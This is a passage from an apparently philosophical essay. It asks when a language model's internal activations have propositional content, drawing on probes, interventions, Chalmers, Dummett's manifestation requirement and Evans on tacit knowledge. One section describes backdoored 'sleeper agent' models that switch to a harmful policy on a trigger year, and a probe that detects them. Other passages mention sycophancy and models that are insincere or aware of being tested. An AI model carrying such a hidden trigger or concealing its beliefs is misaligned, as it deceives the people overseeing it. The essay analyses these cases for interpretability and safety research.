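# When internal states of language models can be said to have propositional content, and what linguistic use shows about it

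## Propositions, attitudes and the internals of a language model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained neural networks compute and why they produce the outputs they do. Researchers in the field often describe their findings in psychological terms, saying that a language model "knows" that a statement is false or "believes" that a game piece is on a certain square. Philosophers call this ascribing a propositional attitude, because it credits a subject with a stance (such as believing, wanting or supposing) towards something true or false. The practice, and the argument about what makes it correct, are ancient for people, but the practice is only a few years old for language models. Some ascriptions to models rest on what the model writes. The harder ones concern content that the model has not put into words and that a researcher claims to have read from the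 numbers inside it.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that anyone who grasps a meaning must be able to show it in their observable use of language. If this requirement applies to language models, it is doubtful that a model has a belief that never shows in its use of language. If it does not apply, some other account has to explain what makes it true that a model believes something. Both cases first require knowing what the numbers inside a model are, and what more a researcher claims about them by writing that the model "believes that" something is so.

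### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the computation as a running sum, which is the easiest way to follow it.

Before a language model processes the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), so every position in the text starts with its own vector. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose vectors each contain 4,096 numbers and pass through 32 layers.

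A layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the vector already there. By this route information about "Eiffel" can reach the vector at "Tower". The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and again adds the outcome. Writing h_ℓ for the vector at some position after layer ℓ:

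h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feed-forward_ℓ

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, L, the network rescales the vector at the final position (LN below) and multiplies it by one more matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step in one line:

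p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W_U LN(h_L))

The final position matters because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole input. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

A language model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training fixes them, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the vectors it computes at a given layer and position for one particular input. Ferrando and colleagues, like many in machine learning, use "representation" to mean activation, so in that sense every model trivially has representations. Philosophers use the word in a stronger sense, for an internal state that stands for something else, and whether an activation does that is in dispute.

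### Probes and interventions

The entries in an activation vector are unlabeled, so researchers have to find out indirectly how they relate to the world. One tool is the probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned parameters, and g converts the raw result into a prediction. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a well-known case in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then successfully trained probes to predict from its activations, for instance, whether a black tile was on square e4.

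A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. As Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also be detecting a correlate, as when word frequency predicts a word's part of speech, and a sufficiently flexible probe may learn to compute the property itself. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original figure. If the difference is small, the original accuracy is due more to the probe's own learning than to what the network encodes.

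Interventions address the question of use. The researcher changes an activation and watches what happens downstream. To erase a property that a probe finds along direction w, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h̃ = h + αv. Activation patching replaces an activation, or part of it, with one copied from a run on a different input. Li and colleagues changed the Othello network's activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, and its moves then suited a white tile better. Chalmers takes this to strengthen the case that the network models the board. The result clearly does strengthen that case, since changing a pattern that was merely correlated with the board would not be expected to change the network's moves. Interventions also have limits, because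 an erasure that changes nothing may only mean that the network holds a second copy of the information, and a steering vector may disturb several things at once.

Interventions reveal a state's internal use, which is its causal effect on later processing and output. This differs from linguistic use, which is using sentences to assert, infer, ask and correct. An Othello network has plenty of internal use but no linguistic use.

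### Propositions and attitudes

Galileo believed the proposition that the earth moves. He could have expressed it in Italian, and an English speaker can believe the same proposition. On the classical view set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, propositions are what sentences express and what people believe, and they are true or false depending on how the world is. A that-clause, such as "that the earth moves", specifies a proposition. To say that an internal state has propositional content is to say that some that-clause states what it represents as being so, and therefore that the state can be right or wrong.

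Two sentences can express different propositions even if they differ only in predicates that apply to the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates this with an example from the logician W. V. Quine. Suppose that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. John may still believe that every animal with a heart has a heart and hold no opinion about kidneys. Under the same supposition, a probe for hearts and a probe for kidneys would have identical training labels, so no accuracy score could support one description over the other.

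An attitude is the stance a subject takes toward a proposition. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Credence is belief that comes in degrees, so someone may have a credence of 0.25 that it will rain. Someone who supposes a proposition entertains it for the sake of argument, without committing to its truth.

Attitudes can also be occurrent or dispositional. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, while a judgement someone is making right now is occurrent. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. This is a helpful first approximation, but it is too simple. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists count an attitude as occurrent only if it is currently influencing behaviour or other mental states. An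 activation with no downstream effects would fail that standard, though it is not part of the weights either, so finding something in the activations does not establish an occurrent belief.

### Four things an interpreter may claim to have found

The most modest claim is to have found a feature. Barez and colleagues define this as a geometric structure in the space of activations, in the simplest case a direction, that predicts the presence or expression of a concept and causally affects it. Usage varies a good deal, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and circuit components among the things called features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues identify a worse ambiguity: "feature" sometimes means the inner state that does the representing (the vehicle) and sometimes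 the thing it represents (the content). If a direction in activation space represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content.

Networks do not come divided into features either. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, redescribes each activation as a combination of a few items from a very long learned list, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that this division is not unique. Different settings give coarser or finer lists, and Williams and colleagues doubt that one of them must be the true one. Accepting several divisions seems right if the aim is to predict or control a network, but it is harder to accept if the aim is to ascribe beliefs. If one setting yields a single feature for unsafe code and another yields five narrower ones, what the model takes the code to be should not depend on which setting the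 researcher chose.

On one standard view, concepts are the components of propositions, as *Golden Gate Bridge* and *large* are components of the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to their model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit that responded to passages about the bridge and pictures of it. Amplifying the unit made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. It is natural to speak of a concept here, though a slightly loose one, since other bridges could also activate the unit. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this unit may mark a trait of the model rather than something the model represents. The definition in Barez and colleagues covers both cases because it includes "presence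 or expression".

Even a complete list of active concepts would not show how they are structured into a proposition, which is what a safety researcher most wants to know. Chalmers observes that if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Adding negation to the list does not help much, since "don't kill humans" and "kill what is not human" use the same three concepts.

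Knowing which proposition a system represents does not settle what attitude the system takes towards it. A lending system might represent that banks often refuse loans to members of some group. As a belief, this could be accurate and even help to correct the injustice, but a goal with the same content would be unjust. The system might also be supposing it temporarily in the course of its reasoning. Chalmers wants interpreters to recover both the proposition and the attitude, and his long-term aim is a running log of a system's attitudes, but he concedes that no broad and reliable technique for this exists yet. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) takes up his call by treating neurons as reasons that favour certain propositions with certain numerical strengths. This attaches propositions to parts of a network, but a reason to believe a proposition still falls short of a belief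 in it.

### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind, to avoid the objection that language models cannot have beliefs because they have no minds. He suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. The category also includes map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of places, which can be accurate or inaccurate without being structured like sentences.

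This move makes sense for anyone who wants to predict a system's behaviour without first settling whether it has a mind. It also avoids relying on a theory of belief, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that none is generally accepted. Some philosophers locate belief in inner representations, others in dispositions to behave. But the move sets aside only the question of mind. It doesn't explain why the thermostat's state concerns the temperature of the room and not the temperature of its own sensor, or the bend in a strip of metal. Chalmers acknowledges that defining the conditions for generalized attitudes "takes some work". Most of that work concerns content, and it remains to be done even if we call the attitude a "model" instead of a belief.

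### What a state means, and what makes it so

The philosopher David Lewis warned in 1970 against confusing the question of what symbols mean with the question of which facts about the people who use them give them that meaning. Theories that answer the first question are called semantic, and theories that answer the second are called metasemantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an anthropologist studying table manners, who can describe which acts count as rude in a community or ask how a community comes to have one set of manners rather than another.

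Chalmers also applies the distinction between semantic and metasemantic claims to inner states. The claim that a certain neuron represents edges is semantic, while the claim that it does so in virtue of its causal connections with edges is metasemantic and contested. Williams and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by asking what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

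How an interpreter could know whether a state has a given content is a separate question from what gives it that content. An anthropologist might learn a community's rules by noticing who gets scolded at dinner, but it would not follow that the rules consist in the scolding. Interpretability researchers often use the same measurement to answer both questions without remarking on it. A researcher might find, for example, that a direction in activation space correlates with the presence of cats. If representing something is a matter of carrying the right sort of information about it, the correlation is part of what gives the direction its content. But if content depends on what the state does later, or on a practice of using words, the correlation is only evidence of content, and possibly misleading.

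Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which this makes a practical difference. The experiment used "sleeper agents", which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, for example the year 2024 in place of 2023, and then to follow a harmful policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues took short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, averaged the activations for each answer, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Scores along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring above a random untriggered one. The exchanges used to compute the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

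MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the trigger shifts the activations so far that many directions would have separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. If they are right, the question about danger may have contributed little. The direction is a good detector, but it gives little support for choosing "that it was doing something dangerous" as the content of what the model knew.

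There is the same gap whenever a researcher reports that a model believed something it did not say, for instance that it was being tested. The researcher's evidence is a vector, a probe's score and perhaps the effect of an intervention. Many propositions would fit that evidence, but the report selects one of them and one attitude towards it, which raises the question of what justifies the that-clause.

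## Dummett's demand that understanding show itself in use

Michael Dummett asked what a person knows when she knows a language. An answer would also tell us when we may credit her with grasping a particular proposition, and so what could justify a that-clause about her. He answered with the manifestation requirement, which is that a speaker's grasp of meaning must be capable of showing itself fully in how she uses the language. He reworked the argument over several decades, but it has four fairly stable premises:

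1. To explain what sentences mean is to explain what a speaker knows when she understands them.
2. Most of this knowledge is implicit, which means that she has it but could not state it.
3. We may credit someone with implicit knowledge only if we can say what would show that she has it.
4. People communicate, and they could not do so if what each of them meant depended on something that nobody else could find out.

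If all four hold, no part of a sentence's meaning can lie beyond what speakers could show by using the sentence.

### Why meaning should depend on use

According to Dummett, philosophers before Gottlob Frege commonly thought of language as a code for thoughts, which a speaker knows because she has linked each word to a concept. In *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje*, the Spanish version of his lecture *What Do I Know When I Know a Language?*, Dummett (1978) objects that this view treats a first language like a second one. We can explain how a German speaker understands French by saying that she translates it into German, because we take it for granted that she understands German. This can't explain how she understands German itself. Hearing a word may bring an image to her mind, but then we have to say what makes the image stand for one concept and not another. Dummett concludes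 that linking a concept to a word can only be a matter of being able to use the word in a certain way. His question about the image applies equally to a language model's activations, since a researcher who finds a vector still has to say what makes it represent what it does.

All this assumes that an account of meaning has to be an account of understanding. Someone might instead write a theory that pairs every English sentence with the condition under which it is true, without claiming that English speakers know any of it. According to *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, a chapter of Bernhard Weiss's book on Dummett, if the clauses of such a theory do not already describe what speakers know, we must be able to ascribe knowledge of them to speakers. Heck explains in *Use and Meaning* that Dummett turns the question of which theory is correct for someone's language into the question of which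 theory she knows.

Ordinary speakers cannot recite a theory of this kind, so their knowledge of it would have to be implicit. It could hardly all be explicit, since a speaker would need a language in which to state the theory to herself, and her grasp of that language would then need explaining. In *What is a Theory of Meaning? (I)*, first published in 1975, Dummett (1993) uses "knowledge" in a rather weak sense. Knowing the theory is simply being able to speak the language, and the parts of the theory correspond to parts of that ability. Heck notes that Dummett gave this view up within a few years. Speaking differs from swimming, which a fish can do without being rational, because people choose their words for reasons and usually know what they mean by them.

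Dummett then needed something between a bare skill and a theory that speakers could state. Wright (1986) describes a proposal that Dummett and others made, on which speakers know the theory's axioms in a serious and literal sense of "know". Gareth Evans and Martin Davies preferred to talk about the causal structure of speakers' inner states. *Dummett's Notion of Implicit Knowledge* reconstructs three arguments for Dummett's proposal, from the rationality of speech, from a dilemma and from the possibility of communication. It remains unclear how knowing a general theory lets a hearer know what somebody has just said. Tsai, in *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?*, argues that Dummett's account does not and cannot explain this. The appeal to implicit knowledge is probably the weakest part of the argument, and according to Heck, Dummett himself found it unhelpful by the time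 of *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991).

The demand for manifestation is easier to defend. English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, though few could state the rule. We credit them with knowing it because they would talk differently if they didn't. Dummett (1978), in *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic*, requires an observable difference of this kind, in behaviour or in capacities, whenever we ascribe implicit knowledge. If two people did and could do all the same things, it would be hard to say what knowledge we were ascribing to only one of them.

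The premise about communication comes from Frege. I can pass a thought itself on to you, whereas I can only tell you what my headache is like. Dummett argues that this would be impossible if what I meant depended on processes inside me, because you would have to suppose that matching processes went on in you. If nobody could establish this conclusively, our belief that we understood each other would rest on faith. If we could establish it by asking for explanations and watching how each of us used the words, that agreement in use would be enough for mutual understanding, and the hypothesis about inner processes would be unnecessary. For Dummett, inner processes may explain how people come to attach meanings to words, which is a topic for psychologists, but they are not what having a meaning consists in.

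To illustrate this consequence, Dummett imagines walking down the street with his wife, stopping, and saying that he has forgotten the address. His knowing the language and speaking those words can be enough to make it true that he had this thought at that moment. There does not have to be a further inner event that was the thought.

### Truths that nobody could detect

Many philosophers hold that to understand a statement is to know what would make it true. *Anti-realist Semantics* points out that many statements we seem to understand would then have verification-transcendent truth conditions, meaning that they would be made true by circumstances we could never be aware of. Dummett used the manifestation requirement to attack this idea. One of his examples, from his 1959 essay "Truth", is the statement "Jones was brave".

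Suppose Jones died without ever facing danger. To call him brave is presumably to say that if he had faced danger, he would have acted bravely. Suppose also that nothing there is to learn about his life bears on whether he would have. A realist, in Dummett's sense, holds that the statement "Jones was brave" is still either true or false, so that someone who understands it knows what it would be for Jones to have been brave, even though nobody could ever tell whether he was.

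She can show that she knows what counts for and against bravery by calling people brave when they stand their ground, withdrawing the word when they run away, and admitting that the evidence about Jones is insufficient. But this doesn't show that she has a further idea of Jones's bravery as a fact beyond all evidence, because someone without that idea could do the same things. "The kettle is boiling" doesn't raise this difficulty, since she can go and look.

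The two sides do differ in practice over logic. Suppose that if Jones was brave, a biography of him contains a mistake in chapter two, and that if he was not, it contains one in chapter nine. A realist may conclude that the book contains a mistake. Someone who denies that "Jones was brave" must be either true or false cannot conclude this until there is support for one of the two cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* traces this way of framing the dispute to intuitionism, a school in the philosophy of mathematics that equates truth with the existence of a proof. For an intuitionist, nothing yet guarantees that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is either true or false. A realist could offer her willingness to draw the inference about the biography as the missing manifestation. Dummett would reply that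 the inference itself needs justifying, and that a habit of drawing it does not show that she has a conception that would justify it.

He had a second case for people who find the realist picture natural, as he admitted most do. In it, everything yellow turns orange overnight and everything orange turns yellow, while our colour vision changes so as to hide the swap. If "yellow" keeps its meaning, we now say many false things, but this makes no difference to anything we do. If "yellow" has changed its meaning, it has done so without any change in how we use it. Either way, truth or meaning has changed while our practice has stayed the same. A determined realist can accept the first outcome, since she always thought that undetectable error was possible. The case makes her position look odd but doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

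Dummett also argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* summarises it, that nobody could learn a language if its words had the links to reality that realists suppose. But he never claimed that realism fails for every kind of statement. In late lectures he allowed that a statement about the past is true if someone suitably placed could have established it. This covers most ordinary history, but not the statement about Jones, because he never faced danger and so nobody could have watched him face it. A reader can also accept the manifestation requirement but reject the larger project Dummett built on it, that of settling metaphysical disputes by first deciding what a theory of meaning should look like. Gaifman (1996) thinks highly of Dummett's analyses but answers no to the question in his title, *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of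 Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*

### Modest and full-blooded theories

A theory of meaning for English might state that "Davidson has a toothache" is true if and only if Davidson has a toothache. This is correct, but it doesn't explain what understanding the sentence consists in, because it takes that understanding for granted. Dummett calls such theories modest. A full-blooded theory would also explain what it is to grasp the concepts involved, without relying on a prior notion of understanding or of knowing truth conditions.

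His critic John McDowell defends modesty. McDowell thinks that once we see that lines like the one about Davidson are obviously right, we should stop feeling that there is a deep further question about what makes them right. Heck replies that if someone asks why she is here, it does not help to tell her that "here" refers to the place where she is speaking, because she wants to know how she came to be there. Someone who asks why "snow is white" is true just when snow is white may likewise want to know what distinguishes that string of words from "blurg is white", which means nothing, and from "grass is green", which means something else. That is a metasemantic question, and a list of correct truth conditions does not answer it.

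Heck seems right about this, and the point applies to much of what interpretability researchers produce. A catalogue that pairs directions in a model's activation space with English phrases is a modest theory, because it relies on the reader already understanding phrases like "Golden Gate Bridge". The running log of a system's attitudes that Chalmers hopes for would also be modest, however accurate it was. A safety team might need nothing more in practice, but anyone who doubts that a label is correct needs an account of what would make it correct.

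### Hearing meaning, and the charge of behaviourism

McDowell's main objection is a dilemma about the word "use". If a description of how people use "snow is white" may include the fact that they use it to say that snow is white, then meaning depends on use, but trivially. If the description may include only the sounds people make and the circumstances in which they make them, Dummett's view becomes behaviourism, the attempt to reduce talk of minds and meanings to talk of outward behaviour. McDowell holds that we hear people say that snow is white, just as we see a lamp on a desk without inferring it from patches of colour. He suspects that Dummett chose the behaviourist option because he mistakenly assumed that we first hear noises and then work out what they mean.

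Dummett accepted the point about hearing. On Heck's reading, it does not undermine his position, because he was asking the metasemantic question of what gives words their meaning, not how listeners find out what words mean. An answer to the metasemantic question cannot start from facts about what words mean, even if listeners never have to infer anything.

The charge of behaviourism is harder to dismiss, because it fits some of what Dummett wrote. If understanding were a practical ability like swimming, it could be described completely without mentioning what the speaker thinks. Heck thinks this refutes the view, since a person who speaks must be capable of thinking what she says. Sanford Shieh, whom Heck cites, argued in 1998 that the usual behaviourist reading gets Dummett wrong. Shieh bases the requirement on the connections between meaning, assertion and justification. We cannot make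 clear sense of two speakers attaching different meanings to a sentence unless they also differ in what they would count as justifying its assertion. Counting something as a justification involves more than making noises in certain circumstances, so on this reading use is more than mere behaviour.

Heck looks for a description of use that avoids both sides of McDowell's dilemma and finds two. The first describes use through the speaker's thoughts. Kurt, for example, says "It is raining" intending his hearer to realise what he believes about the weather. Dummett would reject this description because it takes the content of Kurt's thoughts for granted. The second may mention beliefs and intentions in general, but not the particular thoughts it is supposed to explain. An account of the past tense, for example, could say that speakers' beliefs must reflect their assertions, and could rely on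 their understanding of the present tense, so long as it did not assume that they could already think about the past. Such a description is not behaviourist, but Heck doubts that anyone can work it out for the most basic sentences of a language, and nobody seems to have done so. Dummett can therefore answer the charge of behaviourism in principle, but he still needs to supply such an account. It would also assume a general capacity for thought and reason that comes before language, which matters when the speaker is a machine.

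### Whether communication needs so much

In "Meaning, Use and Privacy" (1982), Edward Craig attacked the argument that meaning must be public for communication to be possible. For me to communicate with you, you have to attach the same meaning to my words as I do, and perhaps we both have to believe that you do. It doesn't follow that either of us must be able to prove it. People may naturally assume that others are like them, and if they are usually right, communication works.

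Dummett would reply that this is the faith he complained of. Heck illustrates the disagreement with a case in which Martians speak a language that sounds exactly like English and use it as we use ours in every actual and possible situation, yet mean something different by some of their words. No amount of conversation would reveal the difference. Dummett argues that if such a case is possible, our ordinary grounds for thinking we understand our neighbours are not good enough, and he prefers to deny that it is possible.

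But one can know that there is a lamp on the desk without first ruling out every hallucination that would look the same, and one can presumably know what a neighbour means without first ruling out Martians. Heck thinks McDowell's remarks about perception belong here, as an answer to the argument from communication. That seems correct, and it considerably weakens the fourth premise, because communication requires only that differences in meaning tend to show up in what people say, while Dummett needed the stronger claim that they must always be able to show up.

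Others accept the manifestation requirement and say that use can meet it, even for truths that nobody could detect. A speaker shows that she understands "brave" when she talks about people who did face danger, and she shows that she understands names, the past tense and "if" in many other sentences. She understands "Jones was brave" by putting these together. She also knows that if "it is raining" is true today, "it was raining yesterday" will be true tomorrow, and this gives her some grasp of what makes statements about the past true, including those for which all the evidence has gone. The reply is strong because nobody tests understanding one sentence at a time, and Dummett himself says that we understand new sentences through their words and the way they fit together. He can still answer that everything the speaker does fits his description of her equally well, as someone who knows what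 would count as evidence, so her use of language is consistent with the realist's account of what she grasps but doesn't show that it is the right one.

### What could show, and what has shown

The arguments about communication bear on two claims, both called manifestation. On the constitutive reading, the content of what someone grasps includes nothing that could not show in use. Dummett takes this view in his essay on intuitionistic logic and in his remark that inner processes explain only the mechanism. On the evidential reading, use is evidence of content, perhaps the best we have, but content consists in something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an evidential version of Dummett's argument, in which a person's behaviour provides no evidence of the links between mind and world that realists believe in. A realist can more easily accept this version, since a lack of evidence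 for those links does not show that they are absent.

Heck proposes to keep the name "Manifestation Constraint" for an intermediate view. Even if thoughts come first and give words their meaning, so that meaning does not consist in use, it might still be true that any difference in meaning would lead to some possible difference in use. This view excludes the Martians but leaves room for an inner explanation of why people mean what they do. After Craig's objection, it is about the most that the argument from communication could support, and even then the argument needs some help.

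All these views require only that understanding could show itself in use, even if it never does. A woman who understands "brave" but dies before ever using the word still meets the requirement, because she would have used it correctly if the occasion had come up. The Martians are a problem for Dummett only because they match us in possible situations as well as actual ones. So the requirement does not exclude a belief that a language model never happens to express. It could exclude a belief only if nothing the model might say in any circumstances would reveal it.

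Even that needs a qualification, since Dummett's argument is about grasping meanings, not holding beliefs. A competent liar understands "I took the money" and shows it when she talks about other people's thefts, but she hides her belief that she took the money herself. We need other evidence to attribute that belief to her, such as what she does with her bank account. The manifestation requirement instead bears on whether she could have a belief with that content at all.

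### From speakers to machines that can be inspected

Dummett was writing about people who talk to one another. An activation is neither a speaker nor a sentence, so his premises may not hold when an interpreter ascribes content to it.

The link between meaning and understanding does not carry over to the activation vector itself, which has an internal use but no linguistic one. If anything understands here, it is the whole model, and the vector is at most part of what enables the model to understand, or a sign that it does. Dummett also followed Frege in holding that a word has meaning only through what it contributes to sentences, because a speaker can't say anything with less than a sentence. By analogy, a direction labelled "kill" would have content only through its part in larger states that represent something as being so, and a list of active concepts would leave out the larger states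 that gave each concept its content. If, as his example of the forgotten address suggests, having a thought requires no inner event beyond competent speech, then failing to find a separate activation for what a model has said doesn't count against the model's having thought it.

The notion of implicit knowledge fits language models in that they follow many regularities of English that neither they nor anyone else could write out in full. But Dummett moved from skill to knowledge because people speak for reasons and know what they mean, and Heck's repair assumes a speaker who can already think. Whether language models can think is disputed. Anyone who applies the argument to them has to show first that they can, or else claim only that they have capacities. The second option is safer, but the swimming fish also has a bare capacity, and on Heck's argument that is too little for meaning.

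Dummett's ban on idle ascriptions still holds almost entirely. Anyone who claims that a model represents some proposition should be able to say how a model that represents it would differ from one that does not. A probe score is an observable difference, but Dummett asked for a difference in behaviour or capacities, and an intervention that changes what the model says comes much closer to that. The difference also has to fit the particular proposition ascribed. For the sleeper agents and the content "that it was doing something dangerous", one would want to know whether a triggered model draws the conclusions that follow from danger, gives reasons that fit it, and corrects statements that deny it, none of which a high score along the direction establishes.

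Dummett also objected to inner states because only their owner has access to them, and he rejected the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's account of mathematical constructions for this reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This objection does not apply to a language model, because anyone who has the weights and the input can compute the same activations and check a colleague's reading of them. If publicity only requires that others can inspect a state, a language model's internal states are public.

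Dummett's other complaint remains, because it never depended on inner states being hidden. Suppose we could scan every speaker's brain, and two people who agreed in every actual and possible use of "brave" had quite different scans. Dummett would say that they mean the same thing by the word and that the scans show two mechanisms for meaning it. Networks can also differ internally without differing in use. If we reorder the numbers that a feed-forward layer computes between its two matrices, and reorder the rows and columns of the matrices to match, the network still gives the same output for every input, but a label attached to the 512th number is now on the wrong one. This change amounts to renaming, but two networks might also reach the same outputs by really different computations. On the constitutive reading, their words would still mean the same.

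Dummett required meaning to be public so that people in a conversation could understand each other just by talking. If the meaning of a chatbot's sentences depended on its activations, its users could not know what those sentences meant until researchers had inspected the activations. On the constitutive reading, then, inspection can show how the model produces its words but not what they mean. On the evidential reading, inspection adds a new kind of evidence, which might be better than the model's own words if we have reason to think that the model is misleading us.

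Because a language model can be inspected and copied, researchers can find out what it would have said if asked, a possibility Dummett had no reason to consider. Nobody could go back and put Jones in danger, but a laboratory that has kept a model's weights and the text it was reading can rerun the model on that text with a question appended, such as whether the model took itself to be undergoing a test. Each position in a transformer can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the added question leaves the earlier activations unchanged. The researcher is therefore questioning the model with the state she wants to know about still in place.

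The answer may still mislead, either because the model is insincere or because it realizes that the situation looks like a test only when it reads the question. In the second case, the answer is weak evidence about the model's earlier state. The researcher also has to decide which ways of getting an answer count. Further training could teach a model to say almost anything, so its answer may show only what it was trained to say. Steering raises the same worry, because the answer may express the vector that the researcher added. Dummett allowed us to ask and press people, but not to teach them to give the answer first, and ordinary questions are the nearest equivalent for a model.

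The manifestation requirement is therefore less of an obstacle to hidden beliefs in language models than it first appears. If a model can use "this is a test" appropriately across many conversations, and if its outputs count as linguistic use, then it meets the requirement for that content. Whether it believes the proposition on a given occasion is a separate question, and activations may be good evidence about it. The requirement is a much greater obstacle when the system has no words for what the that-clause describes. The Othello network, for example, has no sentence for "there is a black tile on e4". Dummett allows that a creature without language could show a few simple concepts in other ways, but on the constitutive reading, linguistic use gives no support for attributing that content to the network. On the evidential reading, the proposition may still be the right one, but the case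 for it has to come entirely from the board, the activations and the moves.

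## Tacit knowledge: crediting inner structure with a theory of meaning

On the constitutive reading of Dummett's demand, two speakers who would use every sentence of a language in the same way understand it in the same way. The philosopher Gareth Evans thought they could still differ, because the states that produce their speech might be organised differently, and a theory of meaning might match the organisation of one speaker but not the other. If he was right, understanding can depend on inner structure as well as use. Language models are well suited to testing this idea, since researchers can alter a model's inner states and observe what changes.

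### Fitting a rule without knowing it

A cyclist rounding a corner moves as certain equations in physics describe, but she doesn't need to know the equations to keep her balance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* raises the same doubt about speakers of English. We could say that the rules of English correctly describe their speech without crediting them with knowing the rules.

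In 1970 Quine pressed this question against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers unconsciously know the grammar of their language. For Quine, behaviour fits any rule that truly describes it, but a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Chomsky needed a middle case, in which rules that speakers cannot state still do more than describe their behaviour. But two different sets of rules can allow exactly the same sentences. If a speaker's sentences fit both sets and she can state neither, it is hard to see what would make one of them the set she follows.

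Theories of meaning face the same problem. Such a theory has axioms about words that entail a theorem about what each sentence means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that different sets of axioms can yield the same theorems, and that a speaker who understands every sentence fits all the resulting theories equally well.

### Twenty words and a hundred sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Evans answered with a language small enough to describe completely. It has ten names ("a", "b", "c" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G", "H" and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald, and "Ga" that John is happy.

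One theory of this language, T1, simply lists a hundred axioms, such as: "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. Another, T2, has twenty-one. Ten say whom the names denote, ten say what the predicates require, and the last says how to combine them. The derivation for "Fa" uses three:

- "a" denotes John.
- An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence joining a predicate to a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

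It follows that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which is an axiom of T1. The two theories also give the same truth conditions for the other ninety-nine sentences, so no conversation in the language could be evidence for one over the other.

Suppose Ann has one inner state for each word, while Ben has a separate state for each sentence. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes the evidence that Evans thought would tell such speakers apart, including how they learn sentences and how they lose them. Ten well-chosen sentences ("Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on) contain all twenty words. Once Ann has worked out from these what each word contributes, she can understand the other ninety sentences without further lessons, whereas Ben has to learn them one at a time. If an injury destroys Ann's state for "a", she loses all ten sentences about John,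 but Ben can lose "Fa" and keep "Ga".

The same reasoning applies to revision. If we persuade Ann that "a" really names John's brother, she will understand all ten sentences with "a" differently. If we correct Ben about "Fa", he will still take "Ga" to be about John, unless he notices the pattern and starts to rely on it, which would make him more like Ann.

This answers Quine by giving a difference between two speakers whose speech fits both theories, but it may not refute Dummett. Ann and Ben use the language identically now, and differ only in what would happen if someone injured or retrained them. Dummett could say that they attach the same meaning to every sentence, and Evans need not disagree, since T1 and T2 assign the same truth conditions. The disagreement is about words. For Ann, "a" is a name for John, whereas for Ben it is just a letter that occurs in ten of his sentences, as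 "can" occurs in "candle". So Evans's example challenges the claim that use settles everything about a speaker's understanding, but it does not show that the meaning of a sentence goes beyond its use.

### Less than belief

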